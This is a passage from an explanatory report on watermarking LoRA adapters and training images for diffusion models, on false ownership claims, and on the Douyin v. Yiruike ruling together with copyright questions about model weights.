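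SDXL was the weakest of the three base models, with a bit accuracy of 91.9 per cent. If the decoding errors were spread evenly, about 96 per cent of pictures would pass the 41-bit threshold. The reported pass rate is 87 per cent, which suggests that the errors cluster in certain pictures or under certain distortions. A creator who works with both SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.4 needs two watermark adapters, because the models' matrices have different shapes.

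Another test shows that a user can switch to a related base model without losing the mark. Wang and colleagues used the watermark with three community models fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion, and the decoder recognised 92 to 97 per cent of unaltered pictures and 88 to 93 per cent of distorted ones. They describe this as evidence that the mark survives fine-tuning, but the test doesn't show what happens if a copyist trains a marked adapter further, which is the more serious threat.

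The paper lists pruning among the attacks a copyist might try but reports no result for it. The tests also omit redrawing a picture with another diffusion model and lowering the adapter's strength. They do not cover someone who collects several adapters from one creator, although they all contain the same watermark update.

### Two teams, two winners

AuthenLoRA did worse in this retest than in the main tests by its designers, Shi and colleagues, which used adapters of rank 320. Wang and colleagues used the official AuthenLoRA code but don't give the rank. The bit accuracy they measured is close to what Shi and colleagues reported for rank 64, where every picture was still recognised. The base model and training pictures also differed, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

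Shi and colleagues found that joint training worked better than a separate watermark adapter, while Wang and colleagues found the opposite. Each team ran its own comparison and found its own design better. The results aren't strictly contradictory, because the separate adapter in Shi and colleagues' earlier test lacked LoRA-Key's gradient correction.

One result in the AuthenLoRA paper even supports LoRA-Key. The separate watermark adapter had a bit accuracy of 95.9 per cent on its own and 96.1 per cent with an ordinary style adapter added, so the style did not weaken the watermark. To settle which method is better, an independent team would need to test both at the same rank and on the same adapters.

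### Protection time

LoRA-Key saves a creator with many styles a lot of training time. Wang and colleagues spent 4.82 hours training the watermark adapter and 0.28 hours attaching it to ten style adapters, a total of 5.1 hours. AuthenLoRA took 15.37 hours for each adapter, or 153.7 hours for ten. The LoRA-Key mark was still recognisable in 99 per cent of pictures across the ten adapters.

The comparison somewhat favors LoRA-Key, because AuthenLoRA's 153.7 hours include learning the ten styles, while LoRA-Key's 5.1 hours exclude the time taken to train the ten style adapters it starts from.

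AuthenLoRA has the advantage when a maker has one style and a hundred licensees, and wants a different message in each licensee's copy. It needs one training run, after which its mapper can change the message. A LoRA-Key watermark adapter carries one message, so the maker would have to train a hundred of them, which would take about 482 hours. LoRA-Key suits makers who want to sign everything they publish, while AuthenLoRA is better for finding out which licensee leaked a file.

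### What a match shows

To check a suspicious picture, the maker runs the private decoder and looks for at least 41 matching bits, as with AuthenLoRA. If the suspect is an online service, the maker can request many pictures and average the results.

Even a genuine match doesn't show which of the maker's adapters someone used, because they all carry the same message. It also doesn't show how much that adapter contributed to the picture. The mark survives when the marked adapter is combined with four others, so a picture can carry the message even if most of its appearance comes from the other four. A maker who accuses a rival of copying a particular style would also need to compare the pictures, or obtain the rival's file and compare the weights, as in Douyin v. Yiruike.

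A bigger problem is that a claimant could fake a match. The false positive rate of one in a million assumes that someone chose the message in advance. It doesn't apply if the claimant ran the decoder on a rival's picture and then chose the output as the message, since all 48 bits would match. It also doesn't apply if the claimant built the decoder to produce the right message from that rival's pictures. A judge who sees only the final score can't tell these cases from a real match.

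In Wang and colleagues' paper, as in the AuthenLoRA paper, the adversary has a marked adapter and wants to remove the mark. Wang and colleagues don't consider someone who falsely claims ownership.

### False claims of ownership

Researchers have known since at least 2019 that people can forge ownership marks. That year, *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* reported a test of two watermarking methods for neural networks. Forgers could make counterfeit marks for networks that already had a watermark, and the detector accepted all of them. The forgery took little computation and didn't require the original training data.

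Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguity Attack Against Text-to-image Diffusion Model Watermarking*, extended the idea to Stable Diffusion. They found that a forger could establish a second, false watermark for a marked model without changing the model, so the real mark remained but was no longer unique. Watermarked pictures have the same weakness. In an experiment in *Attention to Neural Plagiarism* (2026), researchers added a second watermark to pictures that already had one, and the detectors found both at high rates.

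A watermark that is hard to remove offers no protection in these cases, because the forger doesn't need to remove it. If both parties can show a match, a court needs other evidence to decide between them.

The date is the obvious evidence. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether it is enough. They studied classifiers, models that assign labels to pictures. In a typical ownership test, the owner chooses a set of pictures, trains the classifier to label them wrongly in a particular way, and registers the pictures and the wrong labels. An independent classifier should label the pictures correctly, so if a suspect's classifier makes the same mistakes, the judge concludes it is a copy.

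Liu and colleagues simulated a dishonest accuser who registers pictures as evidence before the victim's classifier exists. They altered the pictures slightly so that classifiers would tend to make the same mistakes on them, whoever had trained the classifiers. They tried 100 such pictures in each of six ownership tests, against classifiers they had trained independently on two standard image collections and against Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis service.

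Whether a false claim succeeds depends on how many mistakes must match before the judge finds against the suspect. Liu and colleagues considered a low threshold based on independent models, a high one based on real copies, and a compromise between them. With the compromise, which they regard as the most sensible in practice, the false claims succeeded in every test. Even with the high threshold, they failed against only one of the six ownership tests, and only on some of the image collections.

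Rekognition gave the accuser's chosen answer for about 68 of the 100 pictures, which is above 59, the highest threshold in any of the tests that count such answers. Liu and colleagues knew nothing about Rekognition's design or training data. They needed about ten minutes to prepare the pictures, plus a few hours at most to train some models of their own.

Ownership tests that use fingerprints, which require inserting nothing into the model, have a similar problem. In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prepared misleading test pictures for a method that measures the distance between two models' behaviour. On a collection of dog photographs, the average distance to independent models fell from 0.131 to 0.093. Real copies had an average distance of 0.108, so the method measured the independent models as closer to the original than the real copies were.

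Shao and colleagues propose requiring the model's responses to match a specific signature, not just resemble another model's responses. In their tests, this blocked every false claim and still caught every copy. LoRA-Key's 48-bit message is already a specific signature if the maker registers it in advance. But a dishonest maker can still tamper with the decoder, and neither study tested decoders that read messages from pictures.

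### Registering the mark before release

A dated register would stop the simplest frauds. Before releasing an adapter, the maker would deposit a cryptographic commitment to the message, decoder, threshold and adapter. This is a short code that conceals the files but lets the maker prove later that they haven't changed. Under the procedure Shao and colleagues describe, if two people can both show a match, the later registration is invalid. A forger who needs the released file to fake a mark would always register after the maker.

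Watermarking systems for other kinds of model have similar rules. *MARCO* (2026), a system for models that generate protein structures, records the model's identity and date in a ledger, and an unregistered watermark can't establish ownership. *SWAP* (2025), which protects learned prompts, has developers register the prompt and its watermark with a third party.

The registration date shows only who registered first, and a dishonest claimant can also register early, as the Rekognition experiment shows. If a maker publishes an adapter without registering it, a thief can add a watermark and register the result. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no model with a timestamp of this kind, so almost any maker would have been vulnerable to this at the time.

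A maker in that position may still have the original file. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the real owner can produce the unmarked model. A forger can subtract a fake watermark from the released model and call the result the original, but that result still contains the owner's mark. In LoRA-Key, the unmarked model corresponds to the style adapter before the maker added the watermark. That adapter should contain neither party's message, whereas anything the forger derives from the released file should contain the maker's.

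### A neutral verifier

Someone other than the accuser also needs to test the detector. Liu and colleagues propose that the judge train several independent models and run the accuser's detector on them. If it identifies those models as stolen too, the judge should reject the claim. They add that the judge should limit the number of requests or charge for them, because an accuser could otherwise use repeated disputes to learn how to pass this check.

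For LoRA-Key, the equivalent would be to run the registered decoder on pictures unconnected with the maker. Its outputs should match the message in 24 places on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. If the average is well above 24, the decoder is biased towards the message and the coin-toss formula doesn't apply. The control pictures should include some in the same style as the disputed ones, because a claimant could have built the decoder to respond to that style alone.

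If none of 3,000 control pictures passes the threshold, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident only that the false positive rate is below about one in 1,000. That is still useful evidence, particularly if several disputed pictures match and the controls average close to 24.

A stronger safeguard is to take the choice away from the claimant. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge could generate the test pictures, though this would mean dealing with every owner in advance, including the many who will never have a dispute. LoRA-Key would fit this arrangement well because each maker needs only one watermark adapter per type of base model. A neutral body could train the encoder and decoder, choose a random message for each maker, and hand over a finished watermark adapter, so that the maker controls neither the message nor the decoder.

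One decoder could also serve every maker, but with thousands of registered messages, the body would have to raise the threshold to about 45 bits. LoRA-Key's style adapters on Stable Diffusion 1.4 would pass easily, but on SDXL only around half of the distorted pictures would pass.

Letting outsiders verify the mark conflicts with keeping the decoder secret, because a copyist who obtained the decoder could use it to check whether an attempt to remove the mark had worked. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of ways to protect visual content, notes that in general the owner's secrets help a mark resist evasion, but public arbitration needs evidence that a neutral party can reproduce without exposing those secrets.

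Cryptographic proofs can partly solve this problem by showing that a calculation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. *PVMark* (2025) applies them to text watermarks. The person who runs the detector publishes the result with a proof that anyone can check. A similar proof for LoRA-Key could show that the registered decoder found the message in a disputed picture. It couldn't show that the decoder was fair, so the control pictures would still be necessary.

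*PP-Mark* (2026) applies this type of proof to generated images, but the producer has to attach a proof to each image. That suits a company that runs its own image generator. An adapter maker can't control the software other people use, and a copyist has no reason to attach a proof.

*VOW* (2026), another system for text, assumes that whoever runs the detector may have an interest in the result. Before anyone uses the watermark, the model's owner must publish a signed record that commits to the secret key and fixes the detector's specification. An adapter maker could publish such a record with each release, even without an official register.

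Wang and colleagues refer to a "registered" message but don't say who would keep the register, and they report no case in which a court or platform has relied on the mark. Shao and colleagues note that there are no mature legal provisions for a third-party verifier. A maker using a LoRA-Key match as evidence would therefore have to convince the court or platform both that the decoder is reliable and that the picture matches.

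## Watermarked artworks: tracing an artist's images into a fine-tuned model

AuthenLoRA and LoRA-Key protect people who make adapters. An illustrator whose drawings might be used to train someone else's adapter has to rely instead on a signal hidden in the drawings before publication.

Testing directly whether a model trained on a particular drawing would be more convenient, but such tests work poorly on large image generators. *DIAGNOSIS* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites a success rate of 66.1 per cent for the best of them on Stable Diffusion 1.5, even with full access to the model. A hidden signal gives the illustrator something more distinctive to look for, if it survives training.

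### Why fine-tuning ignores most marks

Ordinary watermarks often don't survive fine-tuning. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Verification of Unauthorized Data Usage in Personalized Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested two on photographs of a dog. They hid the same message in every photograph and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with DreamBooth, a method that teaches a model one subject from a few pictures. The model drew the dog well after 100 to 200 training steps, but even after 500 steps, the watermark decoders read only about half of the message's bits correctly from the model's images, which is no better than guessing.

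Li, Wei and colleagues think this happens because the base model has already learned what dogs look like. Fine-tuning mostly adjusts the details that make this dog different, such as its fur and ears. The model doesn't learn a faint pattern unrelated to dogs, just as it doesn't learn an irrelevant background.

Watermarks in generated pictures have a similar weakness. In *Are Watermarks For Diffusion Models Radioactive?* (2025), none of the watermarks tested passed into a new diffusion model trained on marked pictures. An adapter maker therefore can't rely on an output watermark to detect when a rival has trained a new adapter on the marked adapter's pictures.

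### DIAGNOSIS: bending the pictures

DIAGNOSIS warps each picture very slightly instead of adding a pattern to it. The artist also trains a classifier to tell warped pictures from unwarped ones. To test a suspect model, the artist generates N pictures and finds the share p that the classifier flags. The test reports unauthorised use if

√(N − 1) × (p − β − 0.05) > t × √(p(1 − p))

Here β is the share of unmarked originals that the classifier wrongly flags, and 0.05 is a safety margin. The value of t, about 1.68 for 50 pictures, corresponds to a 5 per cent significance level. If β is zero, p must exceed 13.1 per cent, so 7 flagged pictures out of 50 are enough.

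Wang, Chen and colleagues used LoRA to train 20 models with the marked pictures and 20 without them in each of nine settings. The test classified all 360 models correctly. On average, the classifier flagged 91.2 per cent of the pictures generated by models trained on the marked pictures and 5.1 per cent of those generated by the other models.

The signal weakens quickly when the training set also contains unmarked pictures. In a test on Pokémon images, the classifier flagged 96 per cent of outputs when every training picture carried the mark, 38 per cent when half did, 14 per cent when a fifth did and 12 per cent when a tenth did. The last figure is below the threshold, so the method would not detect that model. The method did better on bird photographs when the marked pictures showed different species from the rest, identifying every model correctly even though only a quarter of the training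 pictures came from the protected set.

Another version of DIAGNOSIS adds a rare word to the captions of the marked pictures, and the model learns to warp its output whenever a prompt contains that word. With only 2 per cent of the pictures marked, the classifier flagged 92 per cent of outputs. But this works only if the adapter maker keeps the captions. When Li, Wei and colleagues replaced them with automatically written ones, the share of flagged outputs fell from 92–100 per cent to 4–15 per cent. An illustrator who posts drawings on a portfolio site usually supplies no training captions, so the version without the rare word is the relevant one.

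### SIREN: tying the mark to the subject

Li, Wei and colleagues designed their own system, SIREN, to make the mark part of what the model is trying to learn. Let L(x, c) be the model's error when it estimates the noise in picture x with caption c. SIREN searches for a mark δ that makes the following difference as large as possible:

τ = L(x, c) − L(x + δ, c)

A positive τ means the model's error is lower for the marked picture than for the original. In a photograph captioned "dog", the mark then contains something the model associates with dogs, so fine-tuning is more likely to keep it.

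The artist can't know which base model or captions a future copyist will use. SIREN therefore calculates the error with a stand-in, a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned briefly on the unmarked pictures. A separate penalty limits visible colour changes.

SIREN's detector gives each picture a score based on how closely it resembles typical marked pictures. It then compares 30 pictures from the suspect model with 30 from a comparison model trained on the unmarked originals. If F and G are the shares of the two groups that score below a given value, the test reports a match when

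largest |F − G| > K × √((30 + 30) / (30 × 30))

K depends on the false positive rate that the artist accepts. For a rate of one in a billion, K is about 3.27 and the right-hand side is 0.845. To meet this threshold, at least 26 more pictures from one group than from the other must fall below some cut-off score, for example 28 against 2. The test responds to any difference in scores, whatever its cause, so the comparison model should resemble the suspect model in everything except the mark.

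SIREN passed this strict test nearly every time in most of its designers' experiments. It worked on four base models other than the stand-in, and on two commercial services, Replicate and Scenario, which choose the base model and training settings. When only 1 per cent of the pictures in a Pokémon training set were marked, 94.2 per cent of tests succeeded at a looser false positive rate of one in 10,000.

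Photographs of celebrities were harder to trace. Li, Wei and colleagues suggest that Stable Diffusion had already been trained on them, so it learned less from them during fine-tuning. Artworks that are already in a base model's training data may be harder to trace for the same reason.

SIREN assumes that a trusted company marks the pictures and keeps the detector. This company would be the neutral party that LoRA-Key lacks.

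### A benchmark that disagrees

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Dataset Watermarking for Fine-tuning Traceability of Customized Diffusion Models*, compared SIREN and DIAGNOSIS with two other invisible marks, DiffusionShield and WatermarkDM. The study appeared in the 2026 Findings of CVPR, a computer-vision conference. The researchers judged each mark by whether it works across subjects and fine-tuning methods (universality), still reaches the output when only some training pictures carry it (transmissibility), and withstands changes to the pictures before training (robustness).

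The experiments used celebrity faces, Pokémon characters and paintings from the WikiArt collection. Each run fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ten pictures for 50 steps. The fine-tuned model then generated five pictures for each of 50 prompts. The table shows detection accuracy for adapters trained without changing the part of the model that processes the prompt.

| Mark | Faces | Pokémon | WikiArt |
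|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionShield | 99.0% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| WatermarkDM | 96.9% | 98.4% | 71.3% |
| DIAGNOSIS | 40.0% | 94.0% | 82.0% |
| SIREN | 55.0% | 57.0% | 53.5% |

DiffusionShield also stayed close to 100 per cent with the other fine-tuning methods. WatermarkDM was weakest on paintings, the category that matters most to artists, and fell to 51 per cent when DreamBooth replaced LoRA. DIAGNOSIS was erratic, scoring 20 per cent on faces with DreamBooth in one configuration and 84 per cent in another. Its scores are all even numbers, which suggests that each test used only 50 pictures, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain such a large gap.

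When only four of the ten training pictures carried a mark, DiffusionShield's accuracy on faces was still about 99 per cent. Wang, Sun and colleagues write that WatermarkDM failed this part of the benchmark, although their own results for it range from 78 to 100 per cent once at least four pictures carried the mark. Blurring or heavily compressing the training pictures did not affect DiffusionShield's accuracy, but strong noise lowered it to between 82 and 100 per cent. The team's own removal method reduced WatermarkDM's accuracy to roughly chance, but DiffusionShield's decoder was still 98 to 100 per cent accurate, so the paper's claim of complete removal doesn't hold for every mark tested.

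The marks also reduced picture quality in some cases. For Pokémon adapters, FID rose from 159 without a mark to 248 with DiffusionShield and 278 with DIAGNOSIS. FID barely changed for WikiArt adapters.

SIREN's accuracy of about 55 per cent in the benchmark is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect detection in its own paper. The paper's test pools 30 pictures, but that can't explain the gap. Even with pooling, SIREN could pass the one-in-a-billion test almost every time only if marked and unmarked pictures had such different scores that a single cut-off would sort more than 90 per cent of them correctly.

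The short training is a more likely cause, since fifty steps is fewer than the dog model needed to learn its subject. Wang, Sun and colleagues also adjusted the strength of each mark to make picture quality comparable, which may have weakened SIREN.

Short training makes DiffusionShield's success more surprising, though. Its pattern may be easier to learn, or its decoder may tend to produce the expected answer even from unmarked pictures, a fault that Shi and colleagues reported in other decoders. The benchmark can't rule out the second explanation because it lists "N/A" instead of detection results for models trained on unmarked pictures. An artist would need those results before relying on DiffusionShield to accuse anyone.

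The benchmark's supplement adds results for SDXL, where accuracy for adapters was 90 per cent on faces, 93 per cent on Pokémon and 70 per cent on WikiArt. It doesn't specify which watermark these figures are for.

A broader comparison, *DWBench* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested 25 ways of marking image datasets, for classifiers as well as generators, and also found that no method was clearly best. Detection became unstable when few pictures carried a mark. When several owners marked their pictures, the methods produced more false positives or detected less. This matters to artists because someone making an adapter for a popular style may collect pictures from many of them.

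### Pooling many pictures

An artist can recover a very weak watermark by combining many pictures from the same adapter. Kim, Jang and Shin (2026), in *Statistical Signal Amplification for Watermark Verification in Low-Rank Diffusion Adaptations*, hid one fixed pattern in 20 paintings by Vincent van Gogh. They trained SDXL adapters of three ranks on the paintings and generated 500 pictures with each. A neural network amplified and extracted what remained of the pattern in each picture, and they averaged the results over up to 100 pictures.

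They measured detection with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen set of marked pictures scores higher than a set of unmarked ones. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A single picture was useless for detection, but 100 pictures gave an AUC of 0.891 at rank 32 and 0.999 at rank 128.

A simple model explains the improvement. Suppose the mark raises a picture's score by 1 point on average, while other differences between pictures give the scores a standard deviation of 5.7 points. The mark is then invisible in any one picture. Averaging N pictures leaves the 1-point rise unchanged but divides the standard deviation by √N, so with 100 pictures it falls to 0.57. The expected AUC is

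AUC = Φ(√N / (5.7 × √2))

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the normal distribution. The value 5.7 fits the rank-32 result for 100 pictures, and the formula then comes close to most of the other rank-32 results.

| Pictures averaged | Formula, rank 32 | Measured, rank 32 | Measured, rank 64 | Measured, rank 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.533 | 0.519 | 0.464 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.639 | 0.680 | 0.835 |
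| 20 | 0.71 | 0.627 | 0.794 | 0.910 |
| 50 | 0.81 | 0.796 | 0.913 | 0.982 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.891 | 0.958 | 0.999 |

An AUC of 0.891 is not enough to support an accusation. Under the same model, a threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of unmarked sets would catch only about 28 per cent of marked ones. To catch 95 per cent with a false positive rate of one in a million, the artist would need about 1,300 pictures. An artist who can download the adapter can easily generate that many overnight, but it may be impossible for one who has only found a dozen suspicious pictures online to get enough.

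Averaging removes only random differences. If the extraction network responds to a feature that all of an adapter's pictures share, such as thick brushwork, a larger sample will strengthen the false signal too. Kim and colleagues tested a model without the watermark, and its AUC stayed between 0.48 and 0.59 with no upward trend. This is reassuring, but they tested only one artist and one adapter at each rank, so the results don't show how much detection varies between adapters.

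The rank-128 adapter also badly overfitted the 20 paintings, which raised its FID at full strength to 288, compared with about 50 for the other two. Few people would publish an adapter that produced such poor images, so the figures for ranks 32 and 64 are a better guide to what an artist would encounter in practice.

### Marks that name an owner

Kim and colleagues looked for one known pattern, but if many artists mark their work, it would help if the mark also identified the artist. *HMARK* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) hides a short message in the picture to do this. It changes the picture through the deepest layer of a diffusion model's U-Net, where the numbers represent broad features instead of individual pixels. On a portrait, the mark may slightly alter the person's apparent age or make-up.

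Every picture with the same message receives the same shift in that layer. The whole training set therefore shares this shift, and a model that learns what the pictures have in common should learn it too.

After LoRA fine-tuning, the detector distinguished marked from unmarked pictures correctly 98.6 per cent of the time and read 95.1 per cent of the bits in an 8-bit message. Eight bits can distinguish only 256 owners. Bit accuracy was 93.7 per cent with 16 bits, enough for 65,536 owners, but fell to 68.7 per cent with 32 bits. If the errors are independent, the decoder would read the whole message correctly in about 67 per cent of pictures with 8-bit messages and 36 per cent with 16-bit messages. An artist with several pictures from the same model could take a majority vote on each bit.

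Li, Ding and colleagues also ran the control that the CVPR benchmark lacks, fine-tuning a model on the same images without the mark. The detector wrongly flagged 6.07 per cent of that model's pictures. Bit accuracy on these pictures was 30 per cent. The usual formula for the false positive rate assumes the 50 per cent expected by chance, so it doesn't apply here.

HMARK is not yet ready to protect illustrators. Its designers tested it on a face generator that works directly on pixels, and they acknowledge that models that work on latents, such as Stable Diffusion, may need additional training. Their main experiment used 10,000 marked images. Detection still worked with 1,000, but that is more than many artists have published.

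### Recognising a style without a mark

A watermark can't help with pictures that are already online, since copyists may have saved the unmarked versions. *RECOVER* (2026) makes this objection to watermarks in general and proposes a detection method that leaves the pictures unchanged.

*StyleSentinel* (Chen, Wang and Lu, 2026) uses the artist's style as a fingerprint. The program first makes extra training examples by describing each artwork in words and redrawing it from that description in the same style. A neural network then learns to turn pictures into lists of numbers so that the artist's work forms a tight cluster and other artists' work falls outside it. A suspect picture matches if its numbers fall inside the cluster.

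StyleSentinel needs only one picture. On 1,000 imitations and 1,000 pictures in unrelated styles, its AUC ranged from 0.989 to 0.998. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it recognised 86 to 95 per cent of the imitations. On the same task, DIAGNOSIS had an AUC of 0.743 to 0.901 and SIREN 0.564 to 0.809. A second team has therefore found SIREN much weaker than its designers did. The comparison is a little unfair to both DIAGNOSIS and SIREN, because they were designed to judge a model from many pictures.

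Chen and colleagues then trained StyleSentinel on one set of an artist's works and tested it on models trained on a separate set by the same artist. The AUC was still about 0.99. They present this as a strength, and it is one for finding imitations. But it also means a match can't show which works the model trained on, or whether it trained on the ones the artist is complaining about.

A stylistic match may not involve an adapter. A base model may already imitate a famous painter when a prompt names the painter. A human artist may also have learned to paint the same way, but the tests don't include human imitators. The unmarked pictures in the main test came from unrelated styles, so they were easier to reject than work by a close follower or a member of the same movement.

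Since copyright generally doesn't protect style itself, StyleSentinel is more useful for finding possible copying than for proving it. An artist could use it to search a platform, then test the most suspicious adapters for a hidden mark. The second test would be necessary because, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, a search of 100,000 unrelated pictures would produce about 1,000 false matches.

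### From a detected mark to a copyright claim

If a hidden mark appears in a model's output and the false positive rate is reliable, the artist has good evidence that the model learned from marked pictures. The artist still has to show who trained it on them, because the developer of the base model may have used the pictures before anyone made the adapter. If the adapter is downloadable, the artist can check this by running the same prompts through the base model with and without it. If the mark appears only with the adapter, the adapter is the likely source. A closed online service doesn't allow this comparison.

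Like an adapter maker, the artist needs a dated record of the unmarked originals, because anyone can watermark someone else's drawings and republish them.

A copyright claim concerns particular works, and these tests don't identify them. If an artist has marked 300 drawings the same way, a match shows that some were probably in the training set, but not which ones. The artist could use a different message for each series, although HMARK's results suggest that only short messages survive training well.

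Proof that a model's maker trained on a specific drawing doesn't establish infringement. The maker may have had a licence, and some artists allow non-commercial training but object to anyone selling the result. The watermark looks the same whether or not the artist permitted the use. Whether unlicensed training infringes copyright is a separate legal question. A generated picture can also carry the watermark without resembling any of the artist's drawings closely enough to infringe.

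## Douyin v. Yiruike: which legal right protects a trained image model

An artist whose drawing was used to train someone's adapter usually owns the drawing, but an adapter maker whose file is stolen may have no right to enforce, because the file contains numbers that a training program calculated. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court addressed this problem on 31 March 2025, in a dispute over a filter that turns selfies into comic-style characters.

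Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, sued Yiruike, which runs the camera app B612, for copying the model behind the filter. Douyin won under Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, but not under copyright law. China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* describes the ruling as probably the first of its kind in China.

### Two comic filters

Douyin launched its filter on 15 June 2020, and Yiruike launched a similar one 50 days later. The two filters produced pictures with the same general style, facial details and even flaws, according to *科技法治典型案例集*, a casebook of technology disputes from the Beijing authorities.

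Douyin had hired artists to draw comic characters by hand and trained the model on these drawings and on matching data from real people. Liao (2026), in *论作为独立财产保护的人工智能模型参数*, a law article on the case, lists four stages of development: choosing the style, producing pictures in that style in bulk, training the model and adjusting it. The model shipped with the Douyin app and ran on users' phones. It was a complete model rather than an adapter, but copying either one can save the same kind of development work.

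Yiruike said it had paid another company to develop its filter independently. The Chaoyang District Court in Beijing didn't accept this and ordered Yiruike to pay 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan in costs, about US$220,000 in total. Douyin had asked for more than 5 million yuan and an order to stop the copying, but the court dismissed the rest of its claims. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the judgment.

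### How the court compared the models

The court had technical experts compare the pictures and the models. They found that the models closely matched in architecture, resolution, activation functions (simple rules applied to a layer's output) and convolutional-layer data. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across a picture to detect features such as edges.

"Convolutional-layer data" could mean two very different things. Liao points out that the "parameters" the court listed were settings such as the number of input and output channels, the size of the kernels and how far they move at each step. Engineers choose these before training. Training then sets the weights, which are far more numerous. For example, a layer with 64 input channels, 128 output channels and 3 × 3 kernels has

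64 × 128 × 3 × 3 = 73,728 weights

but only a handful of settings.

Matching settings are weaker evidence of copying than matching weights. Many networks use 3 × 3 kernels, and two companies that start from the same open-source design could share every setting. They would not arrive at the same 73,728 weights by chance, because training normally starts from random numbers. (They could still have identical weights in a layer if both started from the same trained model and left that layer unchanged.)

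Yiruike argued that Douyin's model came from an open-source one. The courts rejected this argument for lack of evidence, and Liao criticises them for not addressing its substance. Liao also cites a technical commentator who suspects that Yiruike never took the model file and instead trained its own model on pictures from Douyin's filter, a method known as distillation. Distillation could explain the shared style and flaws, but not the matching architecture, unless both companies had used the same public design.

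Yiruike's main weakness was its lack of adequate development records. Douyin had shown that Yiruike could have had access to its model and that the two models were very similar. Yiruike then had to show substantial differences or prove that its contractor had developed its model, but it produced no adequate records of the training data, the training or the later adjustments. The appeal court concluded that direct copying was highly probable, according to the official summary translated in *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*. Because this was a civil case, Douyin didn't have to rule out every other explanation.

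Comparing weights can give clearer evidence of copying for adapters. An adapter contains only changes to the base model, so two adapters don't match merely because they share a base. An expert should compare the product BA for each matrix rather than B and A separately, because different pairs of matrices can have the same product. The expert should also compare independently trained adapters for the same style, to see how much similarity arises without copying.

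A registered watermark could have filled the gap in Douyin's evidence. An open-source design might explain matching kernel sizes, but not why Yiruike's filter would contain a message that Douyin had registered before releasing its own filter.

### Why Article 2 applied

Article 2 is a general rule that requires businesses to compete in good faith and follow accepted business ethics. Douyin had to show that it had an interest worth protecting, that Yiruike acted unfairly and that this caused harm, but not that it owned the model as property.

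The appeal court found a protectable interest because Douyin had invested heavily in the model, which brought Douyin an innovative feature, income and users. The court considered Yiruike's conduct unfair because Yiruike took the result of that investment without paying for the drawings or the training, then used it to compete for the same users. Because the filters were close substitutes, the court concluded that Yiruike had drawn users away from Douyin. It also found harm to consumers and to fair competition in the industry.

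Douyin also claimed copyright infringement, but the published summaries say less about that claim. Liao criticises the court for turning to Article 2 without fully considering whether a more specific intellectual property right could cover the parameters. Liao thinks copyright doesn't fit, however, because an engineer can choose the data and supervise the training but doesn't decide the individual weights, and the weights don't express anything to a human reader.

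Some Chinese lawyers object that Article 2 shouldn't protect what the specialised laws leave out, because a broad fairness rule could remove the deliberate limits in copyright and patent law. Liao doesn't think the legislature meant to exclude weights, since it wrote those laws with human-made works and inventions in mind. But Liao also thinks the ruling goes too far. If any unauthorised use of a model counts as unethical, its developer has something close to an absolute right, with no expiry date and no exceptions for research. Liao proposes a separate ten-year right with exceptions for research, evaluation and safety testing. Someone who fine-tunes an existing model would have rights only in what they added, such as an adapter.

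According to the Beijing casebook, Article 2 also should not be extended to prohibit similarities that result from public research, lawful improvements or substantially different functions. Douyin therefore can't use the ruling to stop others from building their own comic filters.

China's Supreme People's Court listed the dispute among its typical unfair-competition cases in September 2025. It publishes such cases to encourage consistent decisions, so other Chinese judges are likely to consider the ruling. Courts elsewhere are not bound by it, and an adapter maker outside China would probably need a different legal basis for a claim.

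### Copyright

An adapter maker in the United States would first have to deal with the rule that only humans can be authors. The U.S. Copyright Office reaffirmed in its January 2025 report on AI-generated material that human authorship is the basis of copyright protection (Mathur, 2025, *Recent Developments in AI, Art & Copyright*). The federal appeals court in Washington considered the same rule in Thaler v. Perlmutter, in which Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with an AI system as its only author. Thaler lost, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, according to the blogger Garrett Ham.

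Neither the report nor *Thaler* settles who owns an adapter. Both concern AI output, while an adapter is part of the system that produces that output. An adapter's maker would also claim to be its author personally, a claim Stephen Thaler did not make about his work. The New York State Bar Association's *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works* notes that a work containing AI-generated material can qualify for copyright if a person contributed enough.

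The maker's best argument is that copyright protects compiled software, which, like model weights, consists of numbers that people can't easily read. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* raises this comparison in answer to the objection that weights aren't written in a programming language. The maker could add that a person selected the pictures, wrote the captions, chose the settings and decided which version to publish.

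But a compiler translates instructions that a programmer wrote, so the programmer's expression survives in the compiled file. Training doesn't translate the maker's captions or settings into weights in the same way. Repeating the training with a different random starting point changes the weights, even if every human choice stays the same. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, also treats weights as the result of training rather than human authorship. The argument against copyright therefore looks stronger, at least in the United States.

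A maker can still hold copyright in original training code or a creative selection of training pictures. An illustrator who trains an adapter on their own drawings is in the best position. If the adapter has memorised some of the drawings closely enough, the Copyright Office's reasoning suggests that its weights contain copies of them. The illustrator could then sue someone who copies the adapter file for infringing the drawings, without claiming copyright in the weights. A maker who trained on other people's drawings can't do this.

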